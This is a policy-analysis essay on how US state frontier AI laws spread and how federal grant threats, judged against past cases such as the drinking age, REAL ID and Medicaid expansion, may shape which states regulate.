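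Economic competition can slow the spread of a law. A city whose neighbors had no smoking rules risked losing restaurant customers to those neighbors, and the more people nearby lived without such rules, the less likely the city was to adopt its own. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure cut the odds of adoption by 33 percent. Similarly, a legislature might drop an AI bill for fear that companies will build their data centers elsewhere. This fear makes less sense for frontier laws than for smoking bans. A smoker can drive to a restaurant in the next town, but a developer can't escape SB 53 by moving to Texas, because the law applies regardless of where the developer is based.

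Imitation means copying a government because of who it is, without much thought about whether the policy works. Shipan and Volden compare it to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. A small state with no developers to regulate and no staff to read the reports would be imitating if it copied California's frontier law word for word to look equally modern. Shipan and Volden found that a city's odds of adopting a smoking law were three times as high if the nearest bigger city had one. After they controlled for the other mechanisms, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, and the effect weakened by nearly half when they looked two years later. It is hard to tell which mechanism explains why New York's and California's statutes have similar wording. New York may have been imitating California, but developers also had an obvious interest in following only one set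 of rules.

The fourth mechanism, coercion, comes from a higher level of government. Examples include the threat to withhold BEAD money and the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. When a state passed its own smoking law, the odds that a city in that state would pass a similar one fell by 26 percent. When the state expressly preempted local laws, the odds fell by 94 percent. The 94 percent drop is a reasonable guide to how an effective act of Congress would affect new state AI laws, but a poor guide to the effect of the December 2025 executive order, which leaves state laws in force. The comparison is also limited because states have constitutional powers that cities lack.

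A preemption law can cause a rush of new laws if it takes effect after a delay. Shipan and Volden mention a study of North Carolina, which gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules that would survive preemption. They passed 89 in those months, compared with 16 before then. If Congress preempted future AI laws but spared existing ones, and gave states a few months' warning, some legislatures would probably hurry to pass AI laws before the deadline.

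### When Washington pays

Federal grants have often led states to adopt policies. Shipan and Volden cite studies documenting this, including Welch and Thompson (1980) and Karch (2006). States lowered speed limits and raised drinking ages, for instance, because they were threatened with losing highway money.

Federal pressure also changes the shape of the adoption curve. Gray found that only nine states had merit systems covering their welfare employees before the Social Security Act of 1935. Another 32 adopted them after it passed, and the last seven did so once the federal government required them. Adoptions of the welfare programs under the act jumped at first, then fell quickly, without the slow buildup that produces an S-shaped curve.

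In all these cases Washington wanted states to pass something, so its success appears in the data as a date of adoption. With AI, the administration wants states to pass nothing, or to repeal what they have. If it succeeds, the data will show no adoption, just as they would for a state that was never interested. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes federal incentives and penalties as a way of spreading new policies from the top down. The AI order uses the same kind of penalty to stop new policies.

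States can also influence Congress. Connor and Clauset examined 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national. They used 40 features, including the wealth, ideology and urbanization of the early adopters, to predict which would become national. Their models were right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing "no". The number of states that had adopted a policy when it became national averaged about 25, but almost every number from 1 to 49 was about equally common. Having only three frontier laws is therefore not evidence that a national one is far off.

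### Party has overtaken geography

The largest recent study of how laws spread is DellaVigna and Kim (2025), *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*. They assembled 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, taking 549 from an existing political science database and 53 from economics papers. They then fitted an event history model to each decade. Their version of $N_{it}$ has several parts, one for each way states can be similar.

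For each part, they take the third of other states most similar to the state in question and ask whether more of them have adopted the law than chance would produce. (For party control, the similar states are those whose governments have the same partisan makeup.) The measure runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 16 of the other 47 states have a law. If 5 of the 15 nearest are among them, that is about what chance would give, and the measure is 0.01. If 10 of the 15 nearest are among them, it is 0.998. Because every kind of similarity uses the same scale, the weights are directly comparable:

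| Similarity to states that already adopted | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The last row applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. States with divided government did not follow other divided states.

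Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year, which was the average in the 2010s. If the measure for distance rises from 0 to 1, that chance rises to about 7 percent. The same rise in the measure for party control brings it to about 9 percent. Geography mattered throughout and had its highest weight in the 2010s, but party control went from an erratic predictor to the strongest one. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives examples of states copying states run by the same party, including cannabis legalization for one party and voter identification laws for the other.

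DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of an imaginary policy that California introduced in 2000. With the weights of the 1990s, it spread mostly through the West. With the weights of the 2010s, it spread to the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, and became less likely to reach nearby Utah and Arizona. The newer weights would predict New York's adoption of a frontier law. Oregon and Washington have not adopted one, but the simulation gives only probabilities.

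DellaVigna and Kim tested whether party control stands in for what voters want by adding survey measures of voters' policy preferences and data on migration between states. The weight on vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the weight on party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. They also looked at states that switched from divided to one-party government after 1990. Over the next four years, the annual chance of adopting a law that suited the party now in control rose by about 2 percentage points relative to laws that suited its opponents. The chance of adopting neutral laws did not rise. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the weights in the table, since a lobbyist working in several similar states could produce the pattern in those weights without any state influencing another.

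Federal money has not overcome this partisanship. Washington offered to pay the whole cost of covering people newly eligible for Medicaid until 2016 and 90 percent after that, but states expanded the program along party lines. The original Medicaid program of the 1960s, also federally subsidized, spread with almost no relation to how states voted.

DellaVigna and Kim disagree with Walker about wealth. They found no reliable sign that richer or more populous states introduce more new laws or adopt existing ones faster. California had introduced the most, but Texas and Florida were in the middle and small Connecticut was near the top. Only the share of people living in cities predicted which states went first. Method probably explains part of the disagreement, because Walker correlated the score with one feature at a time, and rich states also tend to be urban. The wealth of the three frontier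 states may therefore matter less than it seems to. But fiscal capacity should matter more when passing a law puts federal grants at risk, a situation DellaVigna and Kim did not test.

### The method applied to AI

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, applied event history analysis to AI laws. They studied all 181 AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures listed from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. One model dropped each state after its first AI law, and another let states adopt repeatedly. The analysis included internal determinants, such as income, unemployment, education and party control, as well as adoption by bordering states and by ideologically similar ones.

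States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI in hard times because voters associate it with lost jobs. States with larger economies and states with unified Democratic governments were more likely to adopt a law, though the evidence for both was weak. The governor's party and the legislature's average ideology made no significant difference.

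That may be right, but the data can't really confirm it or rule it out. The inflation figure is the national rate, so it is the same for every state in a given year and cannot explain why one acted and another didn't. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short. And 27 enacted laws are very few for a model with about fifteen variables.

The pattern is clearer in individual votes. Parinandi and colleagues matched the bills to more than 1,700 votes on 32 final-passage roll calls. They separated bills that protected consumers from AI from those that mainly promoted it, such as Utah's 2020 partnership between universities and companies. On consumer protection bills, being a Republican lowered the probability of a yes vote from 99.8 to 84 percent, and conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology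 made a consistent difference. These gaps are modest partly because bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so the most strongly opposed bills had probably already failed.

AI votes also became more partisan over time, dividing the parties less than the average vote did at first and more than the average vote did by the last year of the data.

In some of the models, legislators were more likely to vote yes when unemployment and inflation were high, the opposite of the result for adoption. Parinandi and colleagues speculate that legislators favor AI bills in bad economic times but delay passing them. Or perhaps only bills with broad support reach a vote in those times.

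Adoption by bordering states had no clear effect. The supplement to *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* repeats the paper's analysis with a finer outcome, which runs from 0 for no bill to 4 for a governor's signature, with passage by one or both chambers in between. Across 413 observations, the coefficient on a neighbor's adoption was −0.494 with a standard error of 0.551. The plausible range, about −1.6 to +0.6, includes substantial effects in either direction, so the data are too thin to show whether neighbors matter. Adoption by ideologically similar states also had no significant effect.

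Parinandi said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that the study was "already dated" and that states were not yet passing copycat laws, but expected more of the usual kind of diffusion in the years ahead. New York signed its frontier law four months later. The study's data end before the release of ChatGPT, and so before the 2025 moratorium and the executive order. No state faced a federal penalty for regulating AI in that period, so the study can't show which states would accept one.

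### The laws that did not spread

Most of this research covers laws that spread and leaves out those that failed, a problem called pro-innovation bias. Walker included only programs that at least twenty legislatures had enacted. DellaVigna and Kim left policies with fewer than five adopters out of their model of diffusion, so it would not yet include the frontier AI laws. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) rebuilt Walker's score with the logic of event history analysis to correct several of its biases, but statistical techniques cannot recover laws that are missing from the data.

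Studying only enacted laws is especially misleading when someone is trying to stop laws from passing. Suppose ten legislatures consider a frontier bill and a threat to their federal grants persuades seven to withdraw it. A researcher who collects only enacted laws will find the three states that ignored the threat and may conclude that it doesn't work. The researcher will also misjudge what kind of state adopts such laws, because the seven missing states are probably the ones that could least afford to lose the money.

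Parinandi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by including bills that never passed. In their data, 154 of the 181 bills had not become law, even though the federal government had not threatened any states, so a bill withdrawn in 2026 is weak evidence of federal pressure. A better test would compare how far bills got before and after December 2025, in states that stood to lose a lot of broadband money and in states that stood to lose little. It would still miss any bill that a legislator decided not to introduce.

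Counting each law only as adopted or not also hides whether it was weakened. New York's act would count as one adoption whether or not it had kept the audits in its early drafts. Such data can also miss repeals. Gray's model assumes that a state never gives up a law, and the main database that DellaVigna and Kim used does not record repeals, because they are rare. Colorado would still appear in such data as an early adopter of a broad AI act. Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study the abandonment of policies in the same way as their adoption. For AI laws under federal threat, that would mean a second event history model, in which every state with a law is at risk of dropping it.

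## When a state gives up federal money: a model and earlier cases

The research on AI laws covers years in which no state faced a federal penalty for passing one, so the best evidence on how states weigh such a penalty comes from other policy areas. Every state eventually raised its drinking age to 21 to protect its highway grants, yet ten states still refuse federal money that would cover 90 percent of the cost of expanding Medicaid. A simple rule helps explain the difference, and the cases it doesn't fit are also informative.

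### A rule for opting out

The rule is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the literature. A state opts out if

$$V - E > p\,\lambda\,G$$

$V$ is the value of the AI law to the state's lawmakers, including votes and reputation as well as any harm the law prevents. $E$ is the cost of running it. $G$ is the federal money at risk, and $p$ is the lawmakers' estimate of the chance that the state will lose it. $\lambda$ is how much losing a federal dollar hurts the state compared with losing a dollar of its own. It equals 1 if the two losses hurt equally, and might be 1.5 in a state that would struggle to replace the grant with taxes.

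Dividing $V - E$ by $\lambda G$ gives the tipping point, the value of $p$ at which a state gives up its law. Suppose four states each face a running cost of $50 million and a possible loss of $400 million:

| State | V ($ million) | λ | Tipping point | Regulates at p = 0 | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 300 | 1.5 | 0.42 | Yes | Yes | No |
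| C | 150 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 150 | 1.5 | 0.17 | Yes | No | No |

With no threat, all four states regulate. When $p$ is 0.2, state D does not regulate, because its expected loss of 0.2 × 1.5 × 400 = 120 exceeds its net gain of 100. State C has the same net gain but an expected loss of only 80, so it still regulates. When $p$ is 0.5, only state A regulates.

A stronger threat therefore reduces both the number and the variety of states that regulate. At the start, half the regulating states have lukewarm lawmakers and half depend heavily on federal money. At the end, the only state still regulating has keen lawmakers and can do without the grant. Its law may be good, but it reflects the priorities of an unusual state.

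Threatening to withhold more money has the same effect as raising $p$. At $p$ = 0.2, a threat to withhold $1 billion would leave only A regulating, just as a threat to withhold $400 million does at $p$ = 0.5. Lowering the running cost has the opposite effect. New York and Illinois make developers pay toward their regulators, and if developers paid the whole $50 million, D would regulate even at $p$ = 0.2.

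States probably differ a lot in $\lambda$. Federal funds were the largest source of revenue in 13 states in fiscal 2023, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Are Tackling the Challenges of Managing Federal Funds* (2026).

### Highway money and the drinking age

The drinking-age law is the clearest test of the rule because Congress set the penalty in advance. President Reagan signed it on July 17, 1984. A state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, including beer and wine, would lose 5 percent of its federal highway construction money in fiscal 1987 and 10 percent in fiscal 1988.

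In *National Minimum Drinking Age*, a Congressional Research Service report, Lipford (1984) counted 27 states that did not yet comply. Nine of them already had a minimum age of 21 for hard liquor. Over the two years, Texas stood to lose about $100 million, New York more than $90 million and Vermont nearly $8 million. Lipford warned that losing $8 million could hurt one state as badly as losing $100 million hurt another, because states differ in how much highway money they get and how much they need it. The rule represents this as a difference in $\lambda$.

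Every state eventually gave in and raised its drinking age to 21. South Dakota sued before complying and lost, in the case that set the limits on grant conditions. Cowboy State Daily's *Last Call* (2025) reports that Wyoming held out longest, until 1988. By then the penalty had reached its full 10 percent. Wyoming's lower drinking age had attracted young drinkers from neighboring states, so its bars probably had more to gain from the state's refusal as other states complied.

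The rule easily explains this, because the penalty was close to certain and few legislators cared enough about letting 19-year-olds buy beer to give up road money every year. Some states may have taken so long to comply partly because Congress promised to return the withheld money whenever they did. A state that refused for two years and then raised its drinking age got its money late but lost none of it, so the true $G$ was smaller than the sums in Lipford's report.

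The original law would have stopped withholding money after September 1988, and some critics thought this gave states too little reason to comply. Congress later dropped the end date. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, still withholds 8 percent from any state that lowers its drinking age.

### REAL ID and a deadline that moved

States had much more success against the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set federal standards for driver's licenses. Congress passed it without debate as part of an emergency spending bill, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Real ID Dropouts Leave Security Holes* (2007). States had to reissue every license, store copies of applicants' documents and share the information with other states. The estimated cost was $11 billion, and Congress had provided $40 million, according to American City & County's *Legislators call for repeal of Real ID Act*.

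States that refused to comply with the REAL ID Act had almost no federal money to lose. The penalty fell on their residents, who would be unable to use a noncompliant license to board a commercial flight or enter a federal building. Maine, Montana, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Washington passed laws refusing to comply anyway, according to Insurance Journal's *States have five more years to verify identity, reissue licenses* (2008).

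*State Opposition to REAL ID* (Regan and Deering 2009) counted 21 states that had passed a law or resolution against the act. Only seven states had not started any formal challenge. Smaller, poorer and more conservative states were more likely to object, as were states with strong privacy traditions.

Refusing REAL ID saved a state money because it did not have to pay for a new licensing system, so $E$ was negative in the rule. Poor states had the most reason to want that saving, which would explain why they were more likely to refuse, even though poorer states should be easier to pressure.

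The Department of Homeland Security had said it would enforce the act from May 2008, but it avoided doing so by giving the defiant states more time. Their governors had written letters describing what they had done to make their licenses more secure, and the department treated these as requests for an extension, even though the governors said they were not asking for one. Homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff told South Carolina that Washington "should be interested in results, not words," according to Insurance Journal (2008). Maine's was the only letter the department had not accepted by the deadline, because the state still gave licenses to people in the country illegally.

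Almost a decade after the act passed, a review by the libertarian Cato Institute found that there was still no national ID. It also found that some legislatures had retreated from their opposition and that motor vehicle offices in some states were quietly moving toward compliance. A legislature's vote to refuse therefore did not determine what the state's officials did afterwards.

The REAL ID fight shows that the chance of a penalty, $p$, depends on how many states defy Washington, whereas the rule treats it as fixed for each state. Turning away air travelers from twenty states instead of one would cause a national scandal rather than a local one.

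This can lead the same four states to two different outcomes. Suppose the chance of a penalty is 0.15 if all four regulate, 0.45 if two do and 0.5 if one does. If each state expects the others to regulate, all four will, since even D can tolerate 0.15. But if B, C and D each expect only A to regulate, none of them will join it, because a second state would still face a chance of 0.45. Legislators' guesses about other states then matter as much as their views on AI, and an administration can deter more states with the same threat by convincing each one that few others will regulate.

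### Unemployment insurance in 2009

In February 2009 Congress offered states $7 billion to make more people eligible for unemployment benefits. A state that refused gave up its share but faced no other penalty. Each state's share depended on its taxable wages, so legislators knew exactly how much money was at stake.

A state got a third of its share for counting workers' most recent earnings when deciding whether they qualified. It got the rest if it also adopted two of four other changes, such as covering people who wanted only part-time work or covering people who quit because of domestic violence. Many states already met some of the requirements. States had to make the changes permanent in return for one-time funding.

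Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia took $4.4 billion in total, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Modernizing Unemployment Insurance* (2012). The twelve that took nothing were Alabama, Arizona, Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Texas and Wyoming. They included some of the country's poorest states and one of its largest economies. Texas gave up $556 million and Wyoming $14 million.

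Republican governors such as Rick Perry of Texas called the conditions a federal intrusion, but the head of the states' workforce association told KPBS (2010) that states had "pragmatic and philosophical" reasons for refusing. The pragmatic reason was that the benefits would outlast the federal money, and taxes would eventually have to rise to pay for them.

Auditors from the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General then asked the states directly. In their report, *Recovery Act* (2010), seven states said they were unlikely to claim even the first third, and six of those seven gave higher benefit payments as a major reason. Three said the changes would be politically difficult or unpopular.

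The auditors' other figures suggest that the cost was modest. Of the 19 states that had changed their laws to get the first third, 12 reported that the number of people served rose by less than 5 percent, and only two reported a rise of 20 percent or more. The data were early and incomplete, and states that expected a small increase had more reason to apply, so the states that refused might have faced higher costs. Still, politics probably played a bigger part in the decision than the survey answers suggest, since an official who manages an unemployment office is more likely to tell an auditor about costs than about the governor's ambitions.

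Not all governors stuck to their positions. In March 2009, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tracking the Recession* (2009) named six Republican governors who opposed the money, those of South Carolina, Alaska, Alabama, Mississippi, Minnesota and Louisiana. By 2012, South Carolina, Alaska and Minnesota had collected their full shares, and the other three had taken nothing. Lohr reported in *About-Face* that some of the most conservative states changed their laws as the downturn dragged on. A recession cuts a state's tax revenue, which makes each federal dollar more valuable to it, so a state's $\lambda$ can rise within a year or two and may leave its legislature unable to afford defying Washington.

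### Medicaid since 2012

Medicaid expansion is the hardest case for the rule. In June 2012, the Supreme Court removed the threat to states' existing Medicaid money. After that, a state that refused to cover adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty line lost only the new federal money.

The new money was still a good deal for states. *Governors who refuse to expand Medicaid are doing so for political reasons* (Barrilleaux and Rainey, 2015) cites an Urban Institute estimate that states would pay $31.6 billion toward expansion and receive $423.6 billion, or more than $13 for each dollar of their own. Poor states had the most uninsured people and therefore the most to gain, so under the rule they should have been the first to accept.

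Poorer states were often the last to expand Medicaid. *Why States Expand Medicaid* (Jacobs and Callaghan, 2013) scored each state's progress up to April 2013. A state got 3 points if its leaders had decided to expand and lost 3 if they had refused. It could also gain a smaller number of points for accepting federal planning grants or making it easier to enroll, and lose a smaller number for cutting benefits. The score had a correlation of 0.69 with Democratic control of state government, 0.43 with the generosity of the state's earlier Medicaid rules, 0.42 with its administrative capacity and 0.29 with income per person. Richer states had therefore tended to move faster, but progress was much more weakly related to income than to party control.

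These are simple correlations, and the causes overlap. Democratic states tend to have stronger health agencies, for example, and Jacobs and Callaghan did not try to separate the two. Barrilleaux and Rainey went further, using statistical models to compare political conditions with several measures of need, including life expectancy, deaths from heart disease and the share of people without insurance. In states that were otherwise solidly Republican, a Republican governor was 49 percentage points more likely to oppose expansion than a Democratic one. None of the measures of need helped predict opposition. If anything, governors of states with more uninsured people were slightly more likely to oppose expansion, though that estimate was very uncertain.

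Refusing a good deal on partisan grounds was not new. *Leaving Money on the Table* (Nicholson-Crotty, 2012) reviewed fifty years of refused federal grants and used lessons from recent refusals to predict which states applied to three very different grant programs. Nicholson-Crotty concluded that there was little new about the high-profile refusals of the Obama years, and that partisan and electoral pressures had together influenced applications for decades. States have also refused money for conservative causes. By 2009, 25 states had rejected federal grants for abstinence-only sex education, which first became available in 1998, according to *Saying No to Abstinence-Only Education* (Doan and McFarlane, 2012).

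Party alone does not explain which states accepted Medicaid expansion, because ten that Republicans mostly controlled had done so by August 2015. In *Business Associations, Conservative Networks, and the Ongoing Republican War over Medicaid Expansion*, Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Lynch (2016) asked what distinguished these ten from the twenty states still refusing. They scored each state's chamber of commerce from 0 to 3 on whether it endorsed expansion and had the staff and board members to lobby for it. They also measured the strength of conservative groups that opposed expansion, such as Americans for Prosperity and the American Legislative Exchange Council.

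In late 2012, only party control predicted which states expanded Medicaid. From 2013 to 2015, party control, chamber of commerce support and the strength of conservative networks all mattered. Moving from full Republican to full Democratic control raised the probability of expansion by 52 percentage points, and strong support from the chamber of commerce raised it by 37. Going from the weakest conservative network to the strongest lowered it by 70 points, while a more typical difference between states lowered it by 21. The model covers only 43 states, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but case studies of four states show the same pattern. Michigan and Indiana expanded under Republican governors and legislatures. In Missouri and Virginia, Republican legislatures refused to expand, although the Democratic governors and state chambers of commerce supported it.

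Much of the business support came from hospitals, which stood to gain insured patients and to lose federal payments for treating uninsured ones. A grant is therefore harder to refuse when it pays someone with influence over the governing party, and two grants of the same size can have very different values of $\lambda$ in the same state.

Ten of the twenty refusing states have since expanded Medicaid. The other ten are Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Wisconsin and Wyoming. About 1.2 million adults there earn too much for their state's Medicaid program and too little for subsidized private insurance, according to Becker's' *1.2 million adults in states without expanded Medicaid fall into coverage gap*, which reports a July 2026 analysis by KFF, a health policy research group. A 2025 federal law reduced the incentive to expand by ending a two-year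 increase of 5 percentage points in the federal share of a newly expanding state's other Medicaid costs, according to Becker's' *7 Medicaid expansion updates in 2026* (2026). Lawmakers in Florida and Mississippi still debated expansion in 2026, and South Carolina proposed a partial version, according to Families USA's *Despite Deep Federal Cuts, Medicaid Expansion Continues to Benefit States*.

Five of the ten holdouts (Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Texas and Wyoming) also took nothing from the 2009 unemployment offer. The other five collected their full shares, so a general dislike of federal money does not explain every holdout.

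### What the rule gets wrong

The rule's clearest mistake is to imply that need makes a state comply. Counting political credit for defying an unpopular president as part of $V$ could fix this, since a Republican governor in 2013 could win primary votes by refusing anything connected to Obama. That is realistic, but it makes the rule hard to disprove, because any refusal can then be explained by a high $V$. Using party control as a proxy for that credit makes the rule more useful, because party is known before the decision.

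Poverty may still matter in a way the rule's critics miss. A Niskanen Center commentary notes that the states refusing Medicaid expansion were poor as well as Republican. Mississippi has less than half the economic output per person of Massachusetts and twice the poverty rate, so it would have to cover more people with fewer resources. Even 10 percent of the bill, owed permanently, could be a serious burden there. Jacobs and Callaghan also suggest that states with weak economies may be especially sensitive to small added costs and may doubt that Washington will keep paying. *U.S. Governors and the Medicaid Expansion* (2013) records that Indiana governor Mike Pence compared expansion to the gift of a baby elephant, with the federal government paying for the hay only "for the first few years."

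Barrilleaux and Rainey's results count against this as the main explanation, since party predicted refusals and need did not. But they measured need by how many people lacked insurance or were in poor health, not by how easily the state could pay its share, and a state that badly needs a program can still struggle to pay for it.

The rule also treats each state as a single decision maker. In Missouri and Virginia the governor and legislature disagreed, and in Idaho the voters approved Medicaid expansion themselves. In December 2025 a panel of Idaho lawmakers suggested repealing the expansion, but the governor opposed repeal. $V$ is the law's value to the people who can block it, which may be quite different from its value to residents.

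### How the AI threat differs

The administration wants states to pass nothing on AI, so a legislature that ignores the subject complies with the federal terms. In the earlier cases, a legislature that did nothing was usually refusing the terms, so some lessons from those cases apply in reverse.

| Federal condition | Result if the legislature did nothing | What complying cost the state | Did states know the penalty in advance? |
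|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age, 1984 | Refusal, unless its age was already 21 | Little | Yes, a fixed percentage |
| REAL ID, 2005 | Usually refusal | A share of about $11 billion | Yes, but the deadline moved |
| Unemployment insurance, 2009 | Refusal, unless its law already qualified | Higher benefits, permanently | Yes, in dollars |
| Medicaid expansion, 2012 onward | Usually refusal | Up to 10 percent of the new costs | Yes, a fixed federal share |
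| AI executive order, 2025 | Compliance, unless it already had a disfavored law | Giving up the AI law | No |

Most bills on any subject fail because committees run out of time, the two chambers disagree, or nobody influential cares enough. That made it harder for the federal government to get states to expand Medicaid, but makes it easier to keep them from regulating AI. Legislators who are only mildly interested in AI safety will mostly comply without deciding to.

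But inertia protects existing laws. State C, for example, has a net gain of 100 and faces an expected loss of 80 when $p$ is 0.2. If passing any bill takes political effort worth 30, C will not pass an AI law, because 100 − 30 is less than 80. If C already has the law, repealing it takes the same effort, and C will keep it. Even state D, which would drop out at $p$ = 0.2 without inertia, would keep an existing law. So a state's behavior depends on whether its law came before the threat. California signed SB 53 more than two months before the executive order, while Illinois passed its law almost seven months after it. Illinois is therefore stronger evidence than California that a state will defy the order.

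Poor states now also have a financial reason to comply. Refusing REAL ID or Medicaid expansion spared a state some spending, so a state could be poor and still defy Washington. An AI law costs money to enforce, and defying the order puts grants at risk. A legislature that refused Medicaid expansion to save money has the same reason to leave frontier AI unregulated. The many past refusals of federal money by poor states therefore give little reason to expect them to defy Washington over AI.

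The penalty is also much harder to estimate. Wyoming's legislators could look up how much money their drinking age would cost the state, but legislators considering an AI bill have to guess both $p$ and $G$. Some states will go ahead because their lawyers think the threat is a bluff, so the states that pass AI laws will be selected for that belief as well as for wealth and enthusiasm.

The drinking-age condition lasted because Congress wrote it into a statute and then made it permanent. A new president could withdraw the AI order in January 2029. A state that expects this might pass its law now and give up a few years of grants, or wait until the threat is gone. Frontier AI is changing so quickly that waiting could have a serious downside, which the rule leaves out because it only compares passing a law with never passing one.

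## Fiscal capacity: paying for a regulator and going without a grant

A state that regulates AI must pay people to enforce the law, and it may have to go without a federal grant. The opt-out rule in the previous section has a term for each cost. Enforcing frontier AI safety laws costs so little that the expense probably stops very few states from passing them.

### What the regulators cost

While California's legislature was debating SB 53, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that for outside consultants and eight staff: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). The department said it could not absorb the cost. But the governor's 2026–27 budget proposal gave it 6,093 positions (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), so these eight would be about one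 in every 760.

SB 53 would cost the state more than the estimated $2 million. The estimate includes reviewing incident reports, which the final act assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. That office and the Department of Technology each requested SB 53 money, and the Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the office's request. Planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 also initiated, would cost about another $2.5 million. Even if all of this came to $10 million a year, it would be only 0.003 percent of the $351.7 billion budget that Sisney (2026), in *FYI*, reports for 2026–27, and a fifth of the running cost in the earlier four-state example.

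SB 53 is cheap to run because the state mostly collects documents and does not test models. An Assembly analysis (California Legislature, 2025) called its approach "extremely light-touch." The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers and would almost certainly have cost more. The mandatory safety standards California is now planning may need staff who can judge whether a model is safe, and AI companies pay such people very well.

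New York and Illinois pass much of the cost of a regulator to developers. If New York's office cost $2 million a year and five large developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer.

A state's population makes little difference to the cost, because every state would be supervising the same few companies. The California Justice Department's $2 million team costs about 5 cents per Californian, but would cost about $3.50 per Wyoming resident. Wyoming could afford that but would gain little, since it can already read the documents that developers publish to comply with California's law.

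A legislature can also pass a law without funding it. California's Justice Department said it could carry out SB 53 only with a new appropriation. A poorer state could copy the statute word for word but hire no one to carry it out.

### The Brookings study

The most direct test of whether wealth predicts AI lawmaking is a study from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 AI bills, with at least one from every state, into three groups. Protection bills shield individuals from harm. Transparency bills deal with matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and the origin of online content. Governance bills set up institutions and rules for overseeing AI.

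They then compared states on five conditions: the age of the population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and how the state's voters lean. They used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome. Unlike a regression, which estimates a separate weight for each condition, QCA allows for several different combinations that can lead to the same result.

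Each state gets a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well it meets each condition. Its fit to a recipe is its lowest score on any condition in it, so a state scoring 0.9 on income and 0.6 on Democratic voters fits "rich and Democratic" at 0.6. Researchers then calculate the recipe's coverage, the share of the outcome it accounts for:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

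Here $x_i$ is state $i$'s fit to the recipe and $y_i$ is how strongly the state shows the outcome, such as introducing many AI bills. Suppose one state has a fit of 0.8 and an outcome of 0.9, while another has a fit of 0.2 and an outcome of 0.7. The coverage is (0.8 + 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.63. The recipe accounts for most of the activity in the first state and little of it in the second.

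Each semicolon in this table separates one recipe from the next:

| Bills | Recipes for many bills | Recipes for few bills |
|---|---|---|
| All | Democratic-leaning and younger; high income with a Democratic governor | Republican-leaning; older with low income; older with a Republican governor |
| Protection | Democratic-leaning with high income and high poverty | Republican-leaning; Republican governor; low income with high poverty |
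| Transparency | Democratic-leaning with a Republican governor and low income; the same with high poverty instead | Republican-leaning; low income with a Democratic governor; high income and low poverty with a Republican governor |
| Governance | High income with high poverty; high income with a Democratic governor | Republican-leaning; older with low income; older with high poverty; older with a Republican governor |

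California, New York and Illinois fit both recipes for many bills overall, as do Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, which have no frontier law. Massachusetts and Connecticut fit only the recipe that combines high income with a Democratic governor. South Carolina, Montana and West Virginia fit all three recipes for few bills. Both recipes for many transparency bills had low coverage, and Denford and colleagues suspect that these bills depend more on individual politicians who champion them.

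Denford and colleagues conclude that two separate barriers hold states back, a material one (a lack of money and staff) and an ideological one (a dislike of regulation). Their results on transparency bills show how either can work alone. Rhode Island, Hawaii and New Mexico had Democratic governors but low incomes, New Hampshire and Wyoming had high incomes but Republican governors, and all five introduced few transparency bills. They therefore recommend giving money and expertise to states that lack capacity, and building coalitions or reframing the issue where ideology is the obstacle.

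Party seems to explain more of the pattern than money does. In all four rows of the table, a Republican-leaning electorate is enough on its own to predict few bills. Low income predicts few bills only in combination with poverty, an older population or, oddly, a Democratic governor.

The study is also weak evidence about fiscal capacity. It measures bills introduced, and a legislator can introduce a bill without finding money for a regulator. Income per person is a rough measure of what a state can raise. New Mexico, for example, has low incomes but collects substantial oil and gas revenue. If rich states introduce more bills, that may be because they have more legislative staff or more residents who work with AI.

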